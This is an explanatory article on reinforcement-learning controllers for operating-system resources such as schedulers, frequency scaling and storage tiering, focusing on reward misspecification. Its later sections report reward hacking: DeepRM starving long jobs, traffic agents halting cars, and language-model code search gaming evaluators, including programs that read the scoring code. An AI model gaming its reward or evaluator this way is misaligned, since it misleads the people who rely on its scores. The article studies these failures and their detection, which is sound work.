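# Risks of reinforcement-learning controllers in operating systems

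## How a reinforcement-learning controller manages an operating-system resource

An operating system divides a computer's processor time, memory, storage and network bandwidth among the programs that run on it. Its core, the kernel, does this by following policies. A policy is a rule that maps the observed state of the machine to an action, such as choosing which task runs next, how fast the processor runs, or which blocks of data stay in fast memory. Engineers wrote nearly all of these policies by hand, and hand-written policies are called heuristics. Since at least 2007, researchers have tried to replace or adjust the heuristics with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. This program, called the controller or agent, observes the system and chooses how to set the resource.

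Learning by trial and error on a machine that runs other people's programs carries risks that are absent in a simulator. Those risks depend on what the controller chooses, what it can observe and what reward it tries to increase.

### What an operating-system policy decides

*On a Foundation Model for Operating Systems* (Saxena, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lists the main decisions an operating system makes, the information each needs and the goal it serves. Five of these decisions matter most here.

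| Decision | Observable state | Action | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor scheduling | Priority and running time of each process, state of the hardware | Assign a process to a core | Short completion times, fairness |
| Frequency scaling | Frequencies the processor supports | Choose a frequency | Performance, power, temperature |
| Page allocation | Size of the page table, amount and type of memory | Choose a page size and an allocation mechanism | Fast memory access |
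| Page replacement | State of physical memory | Choose the page to evict | Few page faults |
| Input/output scheduling | Queue state, past delays | Order the requests to a storage device | Short delays |

A core is an independent processing unit on a chip. A page is a block of memory, commonly 4 kilobytes. A page fault is the interruption that occurs when a program tries to access a page that is not in physical memory.

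Some of these goals conflict. A higher frequency speeds up a computation but draws more power and heats the chip, so anyone who writes a frequency policy has to decide how much electricity a given speed-up is worth. The decisions also interact. How long a process takes depends partly on what data the cache policy kept in memory, and the scheduler doesn't control that policy.

### Why fixed heuristics fall short

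The Learning Directed Operating System (LDOS) project, a collaboration of four American universities, argues for learned policies in *LDOS*, a post for SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery. Linux still schedules processors with an algorithm from 1995. Its default congestion control, the rule that sets how fast a computer sends data into a network, is 20 years old. The team cites cases where such rules fail. The kernel may leave cores idle while tasks wait to run, starve traffic of bandwidth, or spend seconds preparing hugepages, memory blocks far larger than the usual ones, without enough benefit to justify the time. The studies behind these examples date from 2016 and 2022, so they are better evidence of a type of failure than of how the current kernel behaves.

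The team blames the heuristics' rigidity, since each contains assumptions about hardware and workloads (the jobs or requests that reach the system) that held when it was written. The team also objects that the heuristics are not coordinated. For example, one Linux policy saves memory by merging identical pages, but it doesn't account for another policy that places pages near the processor that uses them, so the merged page can end up far from a processor that uses it. The team also describes a robot whose navigation program worked well alone but missed its deadlines once an object-detection program started running beside it.

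Newer measurements support the complaint about rigidity. *Polymorph* (Liargkovas and colleagues, 2026) compared Linux's default scheduler with four alternatives on a testbed called Sysman. One alternative let every task keep its core for 20 milliseconds at a time and never let a newly woken task jump the queue. It nearly doubled the throughput of batch jobs on a processor-bound workload. But when a database shared the processor with batch jobs, the same policy raised the database's 99th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, from 18 milliseconds under the default to 4.4 seconds. Under another alternative, which let newly woken tasks pass ahead, that response time was 4.3 milliseconds, but this policy came last on the processor-bound workload.

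Constants in the code behave similarly. In *ML-native Dataplane Operating Systems*, Choi, Bonde and colleagues (2025) varied how many network packets Demikernel, a Microsoft system for very fast servers, fetches at once. No single value gave the best throughput for every number of parallel connections. Demikernel's input/output code alone has at least 29 such parameters.

All this is good evidence that a fixed policy wastes performance when workloads differ, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is the remedy. The scheduler tuner that Sysman and colleagues built uses no reinforcement learning. It follows fixed rules that an AI coding agent wrote once. Every two seconds, it measures how busy the cores are and how much processor time follows each wake-up, then picks one of three settings. Across six workloads, it improved on the default scheduler by a factor of 2.75 on average,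 compared with 2.27 for the best single policy. Reinforcement learning has more to offer where nobody can specify the right thresholds in advance, or where they differ between machines. Even there it has drawbacks, and the SIGOPS post lists several: learned policies need a great deal of data, running them takes processor time, and a wrong decision deep in the kernel can be hard to detect and catastrophic.

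### State, action, reward and return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) sets out for controllers in data centres. At each step, the controller observes a state *s*, such as the current processor frequency and the rate at which instructions complete, and takes an action *a*, such as setting a new frequency. The machine then moves to a new state *s′*, with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*, and the controller receives a reward *r*. The controller's policy π(a | s) gives the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*.

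The controller does not simply try to make the next reward as large as possible. It maximises the expected discounted return, a sum over the future in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now at γ = 0.9, and about 90% at γ = 0.99. The choice matters in an operating system because many useful actions reduce performance before they improve it. For example, moving a page to faster memory takes time now and saves time later. With a small γ, the later savings would count for too little to justify the move.

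### Learning from the reward

Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action. The estimate is the return that should follow if the controller takes action *a* in state *s* and then always takes the best action. After every step the method corrects one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The maximum runs over every action *a′* available in the new state. The term in parentheses is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the update removes.

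Suppose the estimate for running a busy program at 2.3 GHz is 5. The controller tries that speed, receives a reward of 7, and reaches a state where the best action has an estimate of 6. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is 7 + 0.9 × 6 = 12.4. This is 7.4 above the stored value, which rises by a tenth of that gap to 5.74. A small α limits the effect of a single unusual measurement, but the estimate then takes many repetitions to settle. When there are few states and actions, the estimates fit in a table. Deep Q-networks replace the table with a neural network.

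Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy, a function with parameters θ (often the weights of a neural network) that outputs a probability for each action. The controller runs the policy for a while and records the state s, the action a and the return G that followed at each step. It then moves θ in the direction (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s), averaged over the recorded steps, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected return from that state. This update makes an action more probable if its return was above the baseline and less probable if it was below. Actor-critic methods learn the baseline alongside the policy. Proximal policy optimisation, a popular variant, discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. Policy-gradient methods suit continuous settings, such as the share of memory each program gets, for which a table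 would need infinitely many entries.

Methods also differ in what experience they can learn from. A basic policy-gradient method is on-policy, so it learns only from actions that its current policy chose and needs new data after each update. Q-learning is off-policy. The maximum in its formula refers to the best-rated next action, whatever the controller does next, so it can learn from random trials, an older policy or the logs of a heuristic.

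In an operating system, an on-policy learner has to run each half-trained version of its policy on a real or simulated machine, whereas an off-policy learner can begin with records of past behaviour. *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (2026) proposes training a processor power controller on recorded data alone, because adequate simulators are scarce and training on a live system brings noise and reliability problems.

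### One loop of SmartOverclock

A small and well-documented example is SmartOverclock, a Q-learning controller described in *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022). It decides when to overclock a processor, that is, run it above its nominal frequency. Overclocking speeds up some programs, but not those that spend their time waiting for a disk. Either way, the processor draws more power, and the hardware may wear out sooner.

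SmartOverclock runs on a cloud server, beside the virtual machines that customers rent. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, and the provider cannot look inside it. The controller therefore reads counters in the processor every 100 milliseconds and averages the instructions per second over all the cores that serve one virtual machine.

The controller works in one-second epochs. At the end of each epoch, it computes the state and the reward from the instructions per second and the current frequency. It uses the reward to update its estimates, then picks a frequency for the next epoch. It picks the frequency its learned policy recommends 90% of the time and a random one 10% of the time. All cores of the virtual machine switch to the new frequency, and the next epoch begins.

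The random choices, called exploration, let the controller learn the effects of different actions. Without them, a controller that once rated 1.5 GHz best would stay there even after the customer started a job that would gain from 2.3 GHz. In the experiments, the controller could choose 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 GHz. If the random draw is uniform, it lands on the recommended frequency a third of the time, so the controller departs from its recommendation in about one second out of fifteen.

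The reward is a measurable proxy for the real goal. Customers care about how soon their requests finish, but the provider cannot see this, and Wang and colleagues concede that instructions per second is an imperfect substitute.

The researchers tested SmartOverclock on a single two-socket Intel server, with workloads they chose and started themselves. One workload received a batch of heavy computation every 100 seconds and sat idle in between. On this workload, a fixed frequency of 2.3 GHz gave 13% better performance than SmartOverclock but used twice as much power. On a disk-bound workload, the controller kept the frequency low except during its random trials. These results are respectable for a one-line learning rule with three possible actions, but the testbed served no customers, and the design also depends on safeguards around the learner.

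### How a server differs from a game

Many of the best-known results in reinforcement learning come from games, where a program can lose a million times and start again from the opening position. A running server can't start over after a bad decision. If the decision lets a queue of requests build up, the next decision starts with that queue, while users wait for responses.

The controller also works with incomplete information because, as Saxena and colleagues point out, an operating system cannot fully observe the network or the pattern of requests its applications receive. The hardware counters can read the same at two moments that call for different actions, so the Markov property, which the formulas above assume, holds only approximately.

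A controller also has little time to act. Some kernel tasks need an action every few nanoseconds, which Saxena and colleagues judged too fast for the large neural networks of 2023. In the packet-fetching experiment, Choi and colleagues found that the slowest responses became noticeably slower when adjustments were more than about 500 microseconds apart. SmartOverclock can take a full second because it changes a setting and leaves the individual scheduling decisions to existing code. Other designs also get around the time limit by having the learner tune a parameter or select among ready-made policies, while a fast conventional rule makes the individual decisions.

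Even a slow controller has to compete for processor time. Management programs on Microsoft's Azure servers run at lower priority than customers' work and under strict limits. Wang and colleagues give the example of 1% of the processor and 200 megabytes of memory. When the machine is busy, which is when good decisions matter most, such a program may not run at all for a while.

Finally, the effects of a controller's actions arrive late. In data-centre control, Khilji and colleagues put the delay at seconds to minutes for adding or removing capacity, and at minutes to hours for moving a service to another machine. By then the workload may have changed, in which case the reward reflects both the action and the change. They add that the standard methods assume a stable or slowly drifting process, a single number as the reward and a manageable set of actions, and that data-centre control violates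 all three assumptions. Kernels are a different setting, but they also have shifting workloads and conflicting goals.

### Where such controllers run now

Most of these controllers run in laboratories. Rozner and co-authors built a Linux prototype that uses reinforcement learning to shift processor, memory, storage and network shares towards the tasks a user currently cares about. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OS-R1*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model that tunes Linux kernel settings. For whole clusters, *Learning to Score* (2026) applies reinforcement learning only to the weights inside an existing job scheduler, and cites the safety of learned agents in production as one reason not to replace the scheduler outright.

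Experiments of this kind have become easier to run on Linux because of sched_ext, an interface that loads a new scheduling policy while the machine is running. As *MorphSched* (2026) explains, the developer supplies small functions that the kernel calls when a task wakes, joins a queue or moves to an idle core, and the framework can remove the new scheduler if tasks stall. Much of the recent work on sched_ext takes a different approach, however. In *Towards Agentic OS* (2025), language-model agents choose and write schedulers, but no model makes the individual scheduling decisions. Polymorph works similarly.

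The more sweeping designs remain proposals. LDOS is a research programme for a new operating system whose policies would be trained offline, then monitored and retrained after deployment. Saxena and colleagues set out a research agenda for a single model that would make all of an operating system's decisions. Choi and colleagues built a prototype of their machine-learning operating system, but its learner is a simple decision tree that sets one parameter.

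Reinforcement learning appears to be little used in production. In 2022 Wang and colleagues counted 77 kinds of management agent on Azure's servers and reported that none yet used learning on the server itself, but thought 35% could benefit from it. Four years later, Khilji and colleagues wrote that after more than a decade of research, reinforcement learning "is not used in production at scale" in the neighbouring field of service orchestration, which decides how many copies of a service run in a data centre and where. Google's Autopilot, which adjusts the resources of running jobs, relies on recent statistics and a supervised model, which learns from recorded examples rather than by trial and error. The standard scaler in Kubernetes, the most widely used orchestrator, compares one utilisation figure with a threshold.

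According to *Dissecting the Impact of Mobile DVFS Governors on LLM Inference Performance* (2025), the program that sets the graphics processor's frequency on Google's Pixel 6 to Pixel 9 phones raises it when utilisation passes an upper limit and lowers it when utilisation falls below a lower limit.

Machine learning has also been used to write scheduling code for production systems. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to search for better programs, had found a simple heuristic for Borg, Google's cluster scheduler. The heuristic had been in production for more than a year and recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It is readable code that engineers can inspect and debug, and DeepMind counts this readability among its advantages. The heuristic does not explore or learn while it runs.

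None of these works reports a reinforcement-learning controller inside a production kernel, though there may be small deployments or ones that companies have not described publicly. Researchers who study these controllers repeatedly raise three risks. First, the reward can measure the wrong thing, so that a controller increases instructions per second without finishing the customer's requests any sooner. Second, the controller explores on a machine that people depend on, and some of the actions it tries will be bad. Third, learning needs more experience than a changing workload provides, so a policy may be out of date by the time the controller has learned it.

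## Rewards that measure the wrong thing

A designer has a real goal, U, and gives the controller a reward, R, to maximise. For a cloud server, U might be that customers' requests finish soon without wasting electricity. R has to be a number the machine can compute after every action, so the designer picks one that they hope rises and falls with U. Any difference between U and R is reward misspecification. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) uses a practical test, under which a reward is misspecified when the policy an agent finds for it does not meet the designer's expectations. By that test, a crude reward can be good enough if the policy that maximises it is also acceptable under U.

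Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward R by exploiting the difference between R and the intended objective U, without serving U. It can occur even when the learning algorithm works correctly, and better learning can make it worse.

### How optimisation finds the gap

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a convenient formula, devised for language models trained on human preferences. It splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part:

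R = α U + (1 − α) S

Here S is a feature that earns reward but has no value in itself, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward matches the goal. Suppose α is 0.5 and the controller has two actions. The first has U = 0.8 and S = 0.2, so R = 0.5. The second has U = 0.3 and S = 0.9, so R = 0.6. A controller that maximises R learns to take the second action, which serves the goal less than half as well.

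A spurious part makes the reward misleading when S can rise much further than U, or when raising S uses up resources needed to raise U. Both are common on a computer, where programs share the same processor, memory and disks. If U and S instead varied independently over similar ranges, the action with the highest R would still tend to have an above-average U.

The gap is hard to notice in the controller's records because the reward climbs during training whether U or S is rising. A smooth learning curve is therefore weak evidence of progress toward the goal.

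### Proxies that miss the goal

SmartOverclock, the frequency controller described above, uses instructions per second as its proxy. Suppose a program busy-waits, which means it runs a short loop that repeatedly checks whether another program has released a lock. The loop executes about 53% more instructions per second at 2.3 GHz than at 1.5 GHz, but if the other program is waiting for a disk, the lock is not released any sooner. Unless the reward includes a large enough penalty for the higher frequency, the controller will learn to overclock a program that is doing nothing useful. This example is hypothetical, and Wang and colleagues did not report it.

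A better signal is sometimes available. Wang and colleagues cite Hipster, an earlier reinforcement-learning controller that assigns cores and frequencies according to the application's own quality of service, a measurement SmartOverclock cannot access.

The most useful comparison of rewards for a single controller comes from *Sibyl* (Singh, Nadig and colleagues, 2022), which describes a controller that decides whether each page of data goes to a small, fast storage device or a large, slow one. The controller uses a variant of the deep Q-network and runs in the operating system's storage layer. The researchers tested it on real devices, using recorded storage requests from enterprise servers. They limited the fast device's capacity to 10% of the data each workload used, so it filled up and the system had to evict pages to the slow device.

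Sibyl's reward depends on L, the time taken to serve the last request:

- R = 1/L if the system evicted no page;
- R = max(0, 1/L − P) if it did, where the penalty P is 0.001 times the time spent evicting.

Singh and colleagues had also tried two other rewards. The first was the fast device's hit rate, the share of requests it serves. Requests served by the fast device usually finish sooner, but the controller pushed data into it so aggressively that it caused unnecessary evictions. The hit rate also counts every hit the same, although reads and writes can take very different times, as can two requests to the same device if it is busy with internal housekeeping during one of them. The second reward was a large penalty for each eviction and zero otherwise. The controller then avoided evictions by leaving more pages on the slow device, so the fast device was underused. The researchers give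 no measurements for either failure, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Other measurements in the same work show why evictions make a poor target. When the slow device was a mid-range one, Sibyl's final version evicted 20% to 68% less than the four competing methods. When the slow device was much slower, Sibyl put more data on the fast device and accepted more evictions, because each request served there saved so much time. The right number of evictions depends on the hardware, which a reward that only counts evictions doesn't take into account.

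Even Singh and colleagues' reward differs slightly from their stated goal of low average latency. Each request earns the reciprocal of its latency, so two requests that take 1 and 9 milliseconds earn 1/1 + 1/9 = 1.11, while two that take 3 milliseconds each earn only 0.67, although their average is 3 milliseconds instead of 5. The formula therefore favours a mixture of very fast and very slow requests. This did no visible harm on the traces in the experiments, since Sibyl improved performance by about 20% over the best earlier technique. A designer who cared about the slowest requests would have reason to choose a different formula.

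### Averages that hide a minority

A reward can measure the right quantity but add up the measurements badly. Suppose a processor receives evenly spaced short jobs of 1 millisecond each and always runs them ahead of a long job that needs 1 second. If the short jobs use 90% of the processor, the long job gets the remaining 10% and takes 10 seconds. Meanwhile, 9,000 short jobs finish, each in a millisecond. If the short jobs use 99%, the long job takes 100 seconds, and 99,000 short jobs finish in that time.

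| Measure | Short jobs use 90% | Short jobs use 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time of the long job | 10 s | 100 s |
| Mean completion time of all jobs | 2.11 ms | 2.01 ms |
| 99th-percentile completion time | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Mean slowdown | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| Mean squared slowdown | 1.011 | 1.101 |
| Largest slowdown | 10 | 100 |

Mean completion time can hide a long delay to a single job. Suppose a job that needs 1 second of processor time shares a machine with short jobs that each finish in 1 millisecond. If the long job finishes after 10 seconds, alongside 9,000 short jobs, the mean is about 2.11 milliseconds. If it finishes after 100 seconds, alongside 99,000 short jobs, the mean falls to about 2.01 milliseconds, even though the long job's slowdown (its completion time divided by the time it would need on an idle machine) rises from 10 to 100. A controller that decides how many short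 jobs to admit, and is rewarded for a low mean, would have a slight reason to prefer the second case. If short jobs took the whole processor, the long job would never finish, a condition known as starvation. The mean over finished jobs would then be exactly 1 millisecond, the best possible value.

DeepRM, a well-known early scheduler, learned a milder version of this behaviour. In *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) trained this policy-gradient controller to choose which waiting jobs to start on a simulated cluster with two resources, such as processor time and memory. Four fifths of the jobs lasted 1 to 3 time steps and the rest 10 to 15. DeepRM could not interrupt a job once it had started.

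DeepRM was meant to keep average slowdown low. At each step, it received a reward of minus the sum of 1/T over every job in the system, where T is the job's duration. A job that stays for C steps therefore adds a total penalty of C/T, which is exactly its slowdown. The reward matches the stated goal, except that it gives more weight to busy periods, when more jobs are waiting. But it penalizes delays to short jobs much more than delays to long ones. Each step of delay adds a penalty of 1 for a job that lasts one step and 1/15 for a job that lasts fifteen.

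DeepRM learned to use that difference. When jobs arrived at 110% of the cluster's capacity, in 23.4% of time steps it held back a job that would have fitted. More than 99% of these jobs were long, and holding them back kept room free for short jobs that had not yet arrived. Compared with Tetris\*, a heuristic that balances favoring short jobs against packing jobs tightly, DeepRM gave short jobs a much lower slowdown and long jobs a higher one.

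Mao and colleagues trained a second version with a reward of minus the number of unfinished jobs, which corresponds to average completion time. The policies compared as follows at 130% of capacity.

| Policy | Average slowdown | Average completion time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, rewarded for slowdown | 2.81 | 17.55 |
| DeepRM, rewarded for completion time | 4.16 | 15.08 |
| Tetris\* | 4.59 | 16.25 |
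| Shortest job first | 4.89 | 16.59 |

Each version of DeepRM is best on the metric its reward measured. The version trained on slowdown is worse than both heuristics on completion time, although the two goals sound almost the same.

Mao and colleagues present the controller's treatment of long jobs as a sensible strategy that it discovered on its own. They are right if the goal is to minimize average slowdown, but the reward is misspecified if the owners of long jobs have deadlines. Each simulated training run had a fixed number of jobs and ended only when all of them had finished, so every long job eventually ran. On a server that stays overloaded, a long job might never run.

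### Weights between goals that have no common unit

Most controllers serve several goals, and the reward has to combine them into one number, usually a weighted sum. The weights set how much a gain in one goal counts against a loss in another. In an invented example, a program's performance is 100, 120 and 130 at frequencies of 1.5, 1.9 and 2.3 GHz, and the power draw is 60, 80 and 110 watts. If the reward is performance minus *w* times power, the best frequency is 2.3 GHz at *w* = 0.3, 1.9 GHz at *w* = 0.5 and 1.5 GHz at *w* = 1.2. The correct *w* can't be found by measuring the machine, because it depends on how much extra power someone is willing to use for more speed.

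Designers tend to choose reward weights by trial. Sibyl's eviction penalty subtracts a multiple of one time from the reciprocal of another, and the constant 0.001 makes the two comparable. Singh and colleagues chose this constant empirically. The penalty had to be large enough to discourage evictions but small enough that the controller would not choose slow placements just to avoid them. A value that works for one pair of devices may not work for another.

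The unit of measurement can change what a reward favors. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of language models that write systems policies, includes a task in which a program reorders a table so that later processing can reuse cached work. The score is 0.95 times the cache hit rate plus 0.05 divided by (1 + running time). If the running time is in seconds, cutting it from 2 to 1 adds about 0.008, as much as an extra 0.9 percentage points of cache hits. If it were in milliseconds, the same improvement would add about 0.00002, and the search for better programs would barely favor faster ones.

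A weighted sum also lets a gain on one goal offset any loss on another, so a controller can severely delay one program if it saves enough power elsewhere. Some methods avoid this by measuring losses such as delay separately from the reward and setting a limit on each.

### Corrupted measurements and programs that influence them

The machine can also measure R incorrectly. Wang and colleagues describe how this happens across millions of cloud servers when someone misconfigures a driver, or when a counter's meaning changes between processor designs or operating system versions. A learned model usually keeps learning from the bad data and making decisions. Even a small amount can corrupt the model, and no check can recognise all bad data in advance.

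A heuristic that reads a faulty counter also makes bad decisions, but only until the counter recovers, whereas a learner stores the error in its estimates. With a learning rate of 0.1, as in the earlier Q-learning example, a single reading that is 1,000 too high raises the estimate by 100. If later readings are correct and nothing else changes, the estimate is still about 35 too high after ten more updates, and the controller may choose the wrong action until the error fades.

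The programs that a controller manages can also change its reward without any hardware fault, and so partly determine what it learns. Suppose that a customer wants a higher processor frequency and knows that the provider's controller is rewarded for instructions per second. The customer could add a loop of simple, useless instructions that runs faster as the frequency rises. Overclocking would then increase the reward, so the controller would learn to overclock the processor, and the provider would pay for the extra electricity. A developer could arrive at the same trick by accident, by trying many versions of a program and keeping the fastest.

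Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, write that kernel developers distrust learned policies partly because an adversarial application could steer a model into decisions that slow down other programs. They also note that if the system retrains its model whenever conditions change, a malicious process could trigger retraining repeatedly. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate either attack.

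Safeguards can add another source of reward. If a trusted fallback policy earns high reward when it takes over, the controller may learn to trigger the takeover.

### More capable agents exploit bad rewards better

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports an early systematic test of how reward hacking changes with the learner's ability. The agents controlled simulated road traffic, an epidemic response, insulin doses and a plane in an Atari game, but not operating systems. The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for these settings, trained agents on each proxy with reinforcement learning, then scored them on the true reward.

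Some of the proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others replaced a goal with a related measure, such as average speed in place of commuting time. One measured the right quantity over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. Similarly, an operating-system controller rewarded for the response time of one monitored service could take memory from every other program.

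In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars merging onto a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The average rose because the many cars on the highway kept their speed, but the people on the ramp could not get onto the highway. The long job in the scheduling example is in the same position as the stopped cars.

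Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of these it fell suddenly at some network size. Longer training, finer control over actions and better observations had similar effects in the settings where they were tested. A reward could correlate well with the goal and still produce hacking. In most cases the researchers found a clear positive correlation between proxy and true reward, although it was lower for fully trained agents than for the same agents early in training.

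Four of the nine proxies did no such harm, so a larger network does not always make matters worse. The size of the effect in an operating system is also unknown. A Q-learning table with three frequencies can express very few policies, so it allows few hacks. Sibyl's network has 780 weights, and DeepRM's has 89,451 parameters. The experiment mainly shows that a reward that worked with a small network and coarse actions needs testing again when a designer gives the controller a larger network or finer control.

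### When language models write the policy

Since 2025, reports of reward hacking in systems research have come from a different kind of optimiser, which can express far more policies than any of these networks. A language model writes a policy as code, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the best programs go back to the model as examples for the next round. AlphaEvolve, which found the scheduling heuristic for Google's clusters, works this way. The method is evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning, but the score has the same role as R.

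*Let the Barbarians In* describes a task in which a policy decides which graphics processors hold copies of which experts, the smaller networks that make up some large language models. A 168-line simulator scored each policy equally on how evenly it spread the load and how quickly it ran. One policy scored well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, because the score for speed favoured skipping most of the work.

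Another search on the same task found a real improvement. Its policy balanced load as well as an unpublished program from a leading AI laboratory, but ran in 1.51 milliseconds instead of 19.5. A flawed score can lead to real improvements as well as hacks, so a researcher has to inspect the program to tell which it is. Hacking was more common when the model could rewrite the whole file instead of part of it, which fits Pan and colleagues' finding about agents with more freedom.

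*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) reports a more direct form of cheating in a task called CloudCast, where the program must find a cheap way to move data between several clouds. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote programs that consulted the scoring code to find answers. These programs scored above 0.015, whereas genuine solutions reached about 0.01 at most.

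Similar behaviour is common outside systems research. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, calls reward hacking a frequent failure. One user described a program that defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. A reinforcement-learning controller in a kernel usually can't do this, because it only chooses settings such as frequencies and can't rewrite the code that computes its reward.

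A single hack can also spoil the rest of the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a program with an inflated score will be chosen as an example for later programs, which then inherit the hack.

Some results of this method need a closer look even when nobody would call them hacks. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, used a language model to write rules for which object a web cache should discard. The evaluator replayed one recorded trace in a simulator and scored each rule by its miss rate, the share of requests for objects that were not in the cache. After 500 candidates, the best rule for one trace subtracted points for an object's size and 25 more if the object was among the largest quarter. This helps the score because discarding one large object leaves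 room for many small ones, but it may be the wrong policy if the operator cares more about how many bytes the cache must fetch again. The preference for small objects is visible in the rule's code, whereas researchers had to infer DeepRM's preference from thousands of decisions.

In all these cases the search ran in a simulator or a scoring program, so the hacks wasted researchers' time but harmed no users. The reports show that such hacks occur in allocation tasks, but they provide much less evidence about how often they occur or what would happen if a policy that relied on one reached a working machine.

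### Hand-written heuristics have proxies too

Hand-written policies can also fail in these ways. A heuristic that sends each request to the shortest queue uses queue length as a proxy for waiting time, and fails when a short queue contains one very large request. A scheduler that always runs the shortest job first can starve long jobs as badly as a learned policy can. Saxena, Chen and colleagues concede that today's kernels, with their hand-written policies, sometimes take hundreds of milliseconds to handle a page fault. They compare learned policies with driverless cars, which people hold to stricter standards than human drivers even where the cars may be safer.

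The objection is valid as far as it goes, and it means that a learned policy should be compared with the heuristic it would replace, including the heuristic's faults. But learning changes the problem in several ways. A developer writes a heuristic as a few fixed rules. Those rules may serve the proxy badly, but nothing searches for states in which the proxy and the goal diverge. Reinforcement learning does search for such states, as a side effect of maximizing the proxy, and a controller that learns after deployment continues the search on every new workload.

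Heuristics also serve goals that their designers never stated. All the heuristics in the DeepRM experiment start a waiting job whenever there is room for it, which keeps the cluster from standing idle while work is waiting. DeepRM's reward did not account for idle resources, so the controller held back jobs it had room for when doing so increased its reward.

A learned controller has the advantage that its reward is explicit. A designer who finds that R is wrong can correct one formula and train again, which may be easier than finding the faulty assumption in decades of kernel code. Singh and colleagues make a related argument for Sibyl, where the designer specifies what to optimise and leaves the method to the controller. This helps only if the designer can specify the goal well. Dwivedula and colleagues want to fully automate the writing of heuristics, but they still leave the choice of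 goals and of trade-offs such as fairness to people, because these are hard to formalise.

### Repairing the reward

Many services are already judged by tail latency, but rewarding a low 99th percentile instead of a low average would not fix the starvation example. The long job is one in 9,001, so the 99th percentile stays at 1 millisecond. The 99.99th percentile would reveal the long job at 90% load but miss it at 99%, when the job is one in 99,001. A controller rewarded on the 99th percentile also has no incentive to avoid further delaying a request that is certain to be among the slowest 1%. Learning from a percentile is difficult too, because it depends on many requests at once and the controller must work out which of its actions changed it. Mao and colleagues remarked in 2016 that tail performance was "notoriously hard to optimize in a principled manner".

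A fairness term penalizes extreme delays more heavily. If the reward penalizes the square of each job's slowdown, the mean in the example rises from 1.011 to 1.101 as the long job's wait grows tenfold, so the controller now has some reason to help that job, but not much. Penalizing the largest slowdown gives a strong signal, because that value rises from 10 to 100, but then a single unlucky job determines the reward and the controller learns nothing from how it treats the others. Any combination of these terms needs weights, so the designer again has to decide how much each term should count.

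A designer can add a term for every known failure, but Saxena, Chen and colleagues doubt that one formula can list every bad state of a system. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) observes that after each fix, language models tend to start gaming the reward in some respect that nobody had been measuring. Language models are much more flexible than the learners in operating systems, however. A designer has a better chance of closing every loophole when the controller has only a few settings and a small network.

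Another approach is to keep the reward but judge the policy by different measurements. Pan and colleagues trained on the proxy and scored on the true reward, and Singh and colleagues found their two bad rewards by looking at the performance of the whole storage system. For a scheduler, these measurements could include the longest time any task waits. Saxena, Chen and colleagues give the example of a rule that no task that is ready to run should wait more than 100 milliseconds. Checking this rule would reveal the starved job at once, whatever the average.

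A related method rejects any policy that breaks a rule. In another task from *Let the Barbarians In*, policies were meant to save money by running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider could reclaim at any time. A policy that missed a single deadline was invalid, however much it saved. In one version of the task, several early policies cut costs aggressively but missed deadlines. Some of them might have won if the score had been a weighted sum, but the rule excluded them, and the search moved on to policies that took the deadline into account. In simulation, the final policy for that version cost 17% less than a hand-tuned baseline.

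Separate measurements work only if they detect the hack. Sakarvadia and colleagues could remove the cheating programs by their scores because no genuine solution came near 0.015, but a hack with a score of 0.009 would have passed this check. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes a system in which a second AI agent reads each successful program and excludes those that exploit the evaluator. AlphaEvolve's users had a similar critic that checked their experiments for known loopholes before the search began, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that hacks still commonly appeared afterwards.

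Detecting a bad policy from its behaviour is no easier. In 2022, Pan and colleagues made a first attempt with several simple detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They measured how often each detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing would give 50%. The best results were close to 90%, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

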